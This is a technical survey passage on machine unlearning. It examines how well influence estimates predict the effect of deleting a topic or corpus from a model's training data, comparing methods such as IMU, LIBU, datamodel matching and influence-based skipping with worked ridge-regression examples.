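### Abilities that survive filtering

Language models can still learn a pattern after every example of it is removed from their training text. Sindlinger and colleagues describe several studies that retrained models on filtered text. In 2024, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which an article precedes an adjective and a number, and found that models still learned the pattern from related constructions. Patil and colleagues removed examples of a range of grammatical phenomena from an 83-million-word Wikipedia corpus and also concluded that models generalise from indirect evidence.

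Oba and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They inserted invented words into the training text and found that models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect ones. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore ask whether the earlier models had generalised or had picked up leftover word patterns that kept their accuracy slightly above chance. When Sindlinger and colleagues trained their own models on up to 5.6 billion tokens of filtered text, accuracy mostly fell to chance, but they had chosen constructions that should depend on specific examples.

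Filtering harmed models' knowledge of facts less than their grammar. For each fact that a model had learned, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both its subject and its object. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless the name was very common. Accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Of the roughly 660 facts that the full model got right, the filtered model missed 261, but it got about 160 others right that the full model had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to competition between answers. For example, once "Warsaw" is removed from the text, the model can choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the gains and losses may also be due to chance, because the experiment used a single seed and the order of the data differed between runs.

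About 60% of the known facts thus remained after their most direct evidence was removed. Some probably remained because the filter missed unusual names for people and places. Others may be lucky guesses from general patterns, as Christoph and colleagues proposed in 2025 for facts that models recalled even though the two halves of each fact never appeared together. In such cases, an accurate influence estimate for the removed sentences could still be small, because the rest of the corpus supplies the answer.

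Thorough filtering can limit what a model knows about a whole subject. In EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, developers filtered text on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on 300 million tokens of expert-selected papers on the subject. The test questions came from the same kind of papers. The filtered models improved but remained noticeably worse than models trained without the filter.

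That experiment tested a safeguard and did not compare influence estimates with the outcome. None of these studies removed a whole topic from the training data of a language model with billions of parameters and checked the result against an influence estimate for that topic. Isonuma and Titov came closest, removing whole corpora from the training data of a far smaller model.

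## What deleting a topic or a corpus demands of the estimate

A developer who wants to know which corpus contributes most to a model's toxic output needs only a ranking, which stays the same even if every predicted effect is eleven times too small. Deleting one of those corpora without retraining is harder. Researchers call this task machine unlearning and the examples to be deleted the forget set. The task requires new parameters, and a quick way to get them is to apply the parameter change that influence predicts, H⁻¹g, to the trained model. If the predicted change is too small, much of the topic stays in the model. If it points in the wrong direction, the update also alters outputs that should have stayed the same.

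The three views of the error lead to different conclusions about deletion. Koh and colleagues defend influence estimates because they rank groups well, but a good ranking isn't enough for deletion. If the error comes from missing higher-order terms, a Newton step or similar correction should make it possible to delete a topic. If the derivative is wrong, no correction based on the ordinary gradients and Hessian will be enough.

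### One influence update

In the ridge regression with ten B examples, the trained weight on feature B is 0.909, and retraining without those examples brings it to 0. The influence estimate predicts a change of −0.083, which would leave the weight at 0.826, or about 91% of the weight that retraining removes.

Repeating the update helps, but slowly. If we recompute the gradient on the remaining data each time but keep the old Hessian, each update removes one eleventh of the remaining weight, so it takes 25 updates to remove 90% of the original weight.

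Even this works only because the penalty pulls B's weight towards zero. The A examples have no effect on that weight, so without the penalty, further training on them would never change it. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, describe the same difficulty in neural networks. Once training has driven down the loss on the forget set, more training on the retained data hardly changes the model's predictions for the forget set.

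They also measured the directions in which retraining changed the parameters of a ridge regression with 400 features after they deleted five of its 100 random training points. About 24% of the deleted points' squared length lay in directions that the retained points also covered, but those directions accounted for less than 0.01% of the change. Nearly all of the change was in directions where only the penalty's curvature remained. With their penalty of 4, the curvature-share rule implies that a single influence update would be very roughly 75 times too small. The points were random, so a forget set doesn't have to be coherent for the update to fall far short when a model has more parameters than examples.

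### A small topic can have a large curvature share

A topic may make up only 0.1% of a corpus and still supply most of the curvature in the directions that distinguish it. Its share of the curvature in such a direction depends on how much one of its documents adds there compared with an average document from the rest of the corpus. The table leaves out the penalty.

| Curvature per topic document, relative to other documents | Topic's share of the curvature | Influence too small by a factor of |
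|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1% | 1.001 |
| 100 times | 9% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 times | 50% | 2 |
| 10,000 times | 91% | 11 |

A ratio in the thousands is plausible for a direction that encodes a name found throughout the topic's documents and almost nowhere else, though this figure is inferred from convex theory, not measured on a language model. Topics in a neural network share parameters, which would lower the ratio, but damping adds curvature to the Hessian and makes the influence update even smaller.

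### Why a larger step does not repair a wrong direction

Multiplying the influence update by eleven would give the exact result of deleting the B examples, because they affect only one weight. Documents on a real topic also contain ordinary language and facts that appear elsewhere, so their share of the curvature is high in some directions and low in others, and each direction needs its own correction factor.

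In the earlier example, retraining without the mixed group (the ten B examples and 100 C examples labelled 0) lowers B's weight to 0 and raises C's from 0.999 to 1.110.

| Update | B's weight | C's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.826 | 1.099 |
| Influence × 5.1 | 0.485 | 1.511 |
| Influence × 11 | 0 | 2.097 |
| Retraining | 0 | 1.110 |

The factor of 5.1 brings the two weights as close as possible to the retrained ones overall, but it leaves more than half of B's weight in place and pushes C's weight far beyond where it should be. A factor of 11 removes B's weight, but the model's output for feature C is then nearly twice what it should be.

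Georgiev and colleagues found a similar limit in image classifiers. They predicted a retrained model's output for each deleted image using only that image's own effect on the output. The predictions were good enough when the forget set was random but worse when it was coherent, especially for the images that were hardest to predict. No common multiplier made up for the missing effects of similar images on one another.

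### How far the model should move

Many unlearning methods use gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set. It is hard to know when to stop, because the goal is to match a model retrained without the deleted examples, and that model may still do well on them. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that when the deleted examples are chosen at random, the retrained model's expected accuracy is the same on them as on the test data, since both come from the same population and the model has seen neither. A method that drives accuracy on a random forget set towards zero has therefore moved the model away from the retrained model.

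After a coherent forget set is deleted, the correct loss on its examples may be much higher than before, or only slightly higher if the remaining data are similar. Georgiev and colleagues call this uncertainty the missing targets problem. When they applied SCRUB, a leading method that uses a form of gradient ascent, different images reached their correct outputs at different times, and many then overshot. Plain gradient ascent kept test accuracy between 84% and 89% for eight of their nine CIFAR-10 forget sets. For the ninth, a coherent group, accuracy fell to 10.9%, about the same as random guessing among ten classes.

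An influence estimate predicts how far each output should move, so it could supply the missing targets, but only if the predicted effects are the right size.

### The size of realistic forget sets

Forget sets in unlearning benchmarks vary widely in size. TOFU, which tests whether a language model can forget invented authors, has forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of its fine-tuning data. LUME, the benchmark for a 2025 competition on language models, contains invented documents, invented biographies with personal details, and real documents from a pretraining corpus. *Lacuna Inc. at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Kudelya and Shirnin, 2025) reports that LUME is split equally between material to forget and material to retain. The organisers had fine-tuned the models to memorise all of it, so the forget set was half of the fine-tuning data. The corpora that Isonuma and Titov left out made up as much as 30%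 of the training sequences.

Tests of influence-based methods often remove fewer examples than deleting a topic or a corpus would. *RapidUn* (2025), which uses influence to weight examples when unlearning in Llama-3-8B, varies the forget set from 10 to 80 examples. Its advantage over plain gradient ascent was largest with 10. The random CIFAR-10 forget sets in *Attribute-to-Delete* had 10, 100 and 1,000 images, or at most 2% of the training set.

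Many of these forget sets are larger than the removals for which a first-order estimate has good theoretical support, but the percentages alone don't show how hard the deletion is. The ten B examples are only 1% of their dataset, the same share as the smallest TOFU forget set.

### Influence as a weight on other updates

Most published methods don't apply one large influence update. Some use influence only to decide which examples or parameters to change most, and leave the size of the change to ordinary optimisation. *IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) does this for cases where the developer has the forget set but no longer has the rest of the training data.

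1. Treat all but the last layer of the network as fixed, and compute the Hessian of the last layer on the forget set.
2. For each example in the forget set, estimate how much its removal would raise the loss on the whole forget set.
3. Ignore examples with a negative estimate, and convert the others into weights that add up to 1.
4. Take a gradient ascent step in which each example counts according to its weight, then recompute the weights and repeat.

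If all the estimates are too small by the same factor, the weights barely change. The learning rate and the number of steps determine how much the model changes. Fan and colleagues report that the method forgets as much as unweighted gradient ascent while keeping the model 30% more useful on average. This is evidence that influence can direct the updates well, but only weak evidence on whether the estimates predict the effect of deletion.

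Unlike the Newton step, IMU also has to compute its Hessian on the data being deleted, because nothing else is available. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this Hessian omits the retained data's contribution, but argue that it is sufficient for setting weights.

Redundancy can also distort the weights given to examples. Suppose the forget set contains the ten B examples and one example with its own feature, D, which also has value 1 and label 1. The model's residual is 1/2 on the D example and 1/11 on each B example. If examples are weighted in proportion to their estimates, the D example gets about 75% of the total and each B example about 2.5%. The B examples together then get only about a quarter of the total, even though they account for the larger part of the deletion, since the model's weight is 0.909 on B and 0.5 on D.

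Kudelya and Shirnin use influence differently in LIBU, their entry for the LUME competition. They tested LIBU on OLMo-7B, an open language model that they trained with LoRA.

1. Estimate how important each parameter is to the retained data, from the average squared gradient on those data.
2. Change each parameter in proportion to its gradient on the forget set, divided by that importance plus a damping constant.
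3. Continue on the forget set with Sophia, an optimizer that takes smaller steps where it estimates the curvature to be high.

The second step resembles a Newton step because it uses the curvature of the retained data, but it treats every parameter separately, and a learning rate scales the whole update. Kudelya and Shirnin compared three LIBU settings with four standard methods. The table shows the most aggressive and most cautious LIBU settings. Higher is better in every column, and the competition required at least 0.371 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

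| Method | Forgetting and retention tasks | Resistance to membership inference | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBU, aggressive | 0.118 | 0.0 | 0.354 |
| LIBU, cautious | 0.280 | 0.0 | 0.483 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 |
| KL minimization | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 |
| NPO | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 |

A membership inference attack tries to tell whether particular examples were in the training data. LIBU's cautious setting did best on the tasks and on MMLU, but every LIBU setting scored zero against this attack. The model had therefore stopped repeating some of the text but still didn't resemble a model that had never seen it. The first and last settings differ in learning rate, number of epochs, damping and other things, so tuning mattered a great deal. Kudelya and Shirnin did not test the influence step without Sophia, so the results can't show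 how much that step contributed.

### Predicting the retrained outputs and training towards them

Georgiev and colleagues use attribution to predict what a model retrained without the forget set would output, then fine-tune the existing model towards those predictions. They first tested the fine-tuning alone, using real outputs from retrained models, a method they call oracle matching.

For each image, 100 unlearned models were compared with 100 retrained ones by their distributions of the margin, which measures how strongly a model favours the correct class. Oracle matching came close to the retrained distributions with less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Training from scratch on the retained data needed more than 60% of that computation to do as well on the forget set. Oracle matching's fine-tuning used all of the forget set but could use as little as 4% of the retained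 images.

For these forget sets, a model close to the trained one could reproduce the retrained model's outputs, and the main difficulty was knowing which outputs to aim for. This is some evidence against the view that influence fails because it describes only a small move away from the trained model.

Their practical method, datamodel matching, replaces the real outputs with predictions.

1. Train many models on random halves of the data.
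2. For each image whose output is needed, fit a linear datamodel with one number per training example.
3. Start from the trained model's output and subtract the numbers for the forget set. The result is the target.
4. Fine-tune the trained model to match the targets for the forget set and for a sample of the retained images.

Georgiev and colleagues tested datamodel matching on a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. CIFAR-10 had three random forget sets and six coherent ones, such as dogs facing the same way. Living-17 had one random set of 500 images and two coherent sets of 200. Datamodel matching came nearly as close to retraining as oracle matching did, and clearly beat the earlier fine-tuning methods. The models it produced for CIFAR-10 kept a test accuracy between 89.4% and 90% for all nine forget sets. The match to retraining was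 weakest for some retained and test images.

Datamodels succeed on coherent groups even though their predictions are additive, partly because they learn from training sets in which half of the group is usually missing. In the ridge example, a linear datamodel fitted to very many random halves of the training set would predict a change of −0.36 in B's weight. That is much better than the −0.083 predicted by influence, but it would still leave 60% of the weight.

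No such shortfall appeared on CIFAR-10, where Georgiev and colleagues slightly improved the predictions by multiplying them by about 0.9. The forget sets were probably easier in this respect than the B examples, because removing some dogs that face one way leaves thousands of other dogs in the training set. Georgiev and colleagues chose small subpopulations because they consider them harder to unlearn than an entire class, but the experiments don't show whether the sum would stay accurate if nearly all the evidence for something were removed.

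These experiments also show that a ranking score is a poor guide to how well deletion will work. As the number of models used to fit the datamodels rose from 1,000 to 40,000, the LDS kept improving, but the quality of unlearning began to level off. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this happens because the LDS is measured on large random subsets, while unlearning depends on small, non-random groups. Unlearning with TRAK, which took a thousandth of the computation, was worse than with fitted datamodels but better than with the earlier methods.

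The stated savings leave out the computation needed to fit the datamodels. The main results used 20,000 models, though 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. Training 1,000 models on half the data takes about as much computation as 500 full training runs, so the method would save computation overall only after more than 500 deletion requests. After many requests, the datamodels might also need refitting because the model would have drifted from the one they describe. Extending the method to language models would also take a lot of computation, since it needs a prediction for every possible class and a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

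### Skipping examples with low influence

In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) argue that a developer can save time by not unlearning examples that hardly affected the model. They rank the training set by influence, drop the lowest-ranked examples from the forget set, and apply an existing unlearning method to the rest. They can also drop low-ranked examples from the retained data, which saves more time in methods that train on those data.

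With leading methods from a 2023 unlearning competition, skipping these examples cut running time by up to about half on CIFAR-10 and had little effect on accuracy. It also did not make a membership inference attack more accurate. For the top-ranked method, the attack was right 50.9% of the time after unlearning the full forget set and 50.7% after skipping any examples in the lowest 60%, with a margin of error of about one point.

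These tests are weak evidence that the skipped examples have no joint effect. A retrained model should keep high accuracy on randomly deleted examples, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that unlearning has worked. The attack also applies one rule to all examples, and Georgiev and colleagues note that attacks which model each example separately are much more demanding. The comparison includes no result for the model before unlearning, so it is unclear how much the unlearning achieved and therefore how much the shortcut could have reduced its success.

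A more direct test is to retrain without the lowest-ranked examples. If they were jointly unimportant, the new model should classify them as accurately as before. On CIFAR-10, accuracy held for all the ranking methods up to about 2,000 removed images, or 4% of the training set, and then fell rapidly. The best ranking raised the limit to about 5,000 images, and to about 8,000 examples on a question-answering dataset. Both limits are far below 60% of the training data. Kleiman and colleagues also prove an error bound for the influence estimate, but like Giordano and colleagues' bound, it covers only small removals, and neural networks may not meet its conditions.

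The ridge model shows why low individual influence is a poor reason to skip part of a topic. If m examples share a feature that no others have, removing one of them is predicted to change the feature's weight by 1/(m + 1)², but removing them all actually changes it by m/(m + 1).

| Examples with the feature | Predicted effect of removing one | Actual effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.909 |
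| 100 | 0.000098 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000010 | 0.999 |

The better a corpus covers a topic, the less each document on it matters individually, even though the model has learned more from the documents together. A rule that skips the documents ranked least influential would therefore skip the best-covered topics first. If someone asked to delete such a topic, the rule could skip the whole forget set.

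The shortcut is more reasonable when the deletion requests come from scattered individuals, because similar data from other people remain in the training set. Kleiman and colleagues found that they could skip fewer images on CIFAR-100, where each class has fewer examples, which suggests that how many can safely be skipped depends on how much similar data remains. It would be safer to estimate the joint effect of the skipped examples, or to retrain once without them, before treating them as harmless.

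### Deciding which documents belong to the topic

Even an exact method removes the effect of only the examples it is given. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that most of the literature calls by the same name. Untraining removes the effect of the given examples, so the model to match is one retrained without them. Unlearning, in the paper's narrower sense, removes a concept or behaviour of which those examples are only a sample, so the model to match is one retrained without any example of it.

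A person's request to remove their own data is usually a case of untraining, while removing dangerous knowledge is a case of unlearning. The two goals coincide if the list of examples to remove is complete. If the list is incomplete and the listed examples had little effect on the model, untraining them means leaving the model alone, whereas unlearning the concept may require a large change.

An influence estimate predicts the effect of removing listed examples, so it addresses the first goal. In the ridge example, if a developer found nine of the ten B examples and retrained without them, the weight would still be 0.5, or 55% of the original. If the developer found only five, the weight would be 92% of the original. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of corrupted training data by Goel and colleagues, in which methods designed for a complete list failed catastrophically when only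 part of the corruption was known.

Removing too many documents can do less harm than missing a few. If the developer also removed 50 A examples by mistake, retraining would change A's weight by only 0.00005, because 940 others remain. The mistake would matter more if a removed document were the only source of something worth keeping. Many documents also cover several subjects, so removing a whole document to delete one subject also removes its material on the others.

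Influence scores might help to complete the list, but they have the same weakness here as in the shortcut. Yu and colleagues found that the more documents stated a fact, the smaller the share of them such scores recovered. A search by subject or keyword isn't affected by how redundant a document is, though it can miss indirect evidence. Some abilities survive even careful filtering.

Developers who work with someone else's pretrained model may not have its training data. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the forget set may then contain text on which the model never trained. An influence formula will still return a number for such text, but that number cannot be the effect of removing it from the training data. Even with the full training data, some abilities have no natural set of examples to leave out, and so no retrained model to compare the estimate with. For example, a model may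 learn to detect edges from almost any image.
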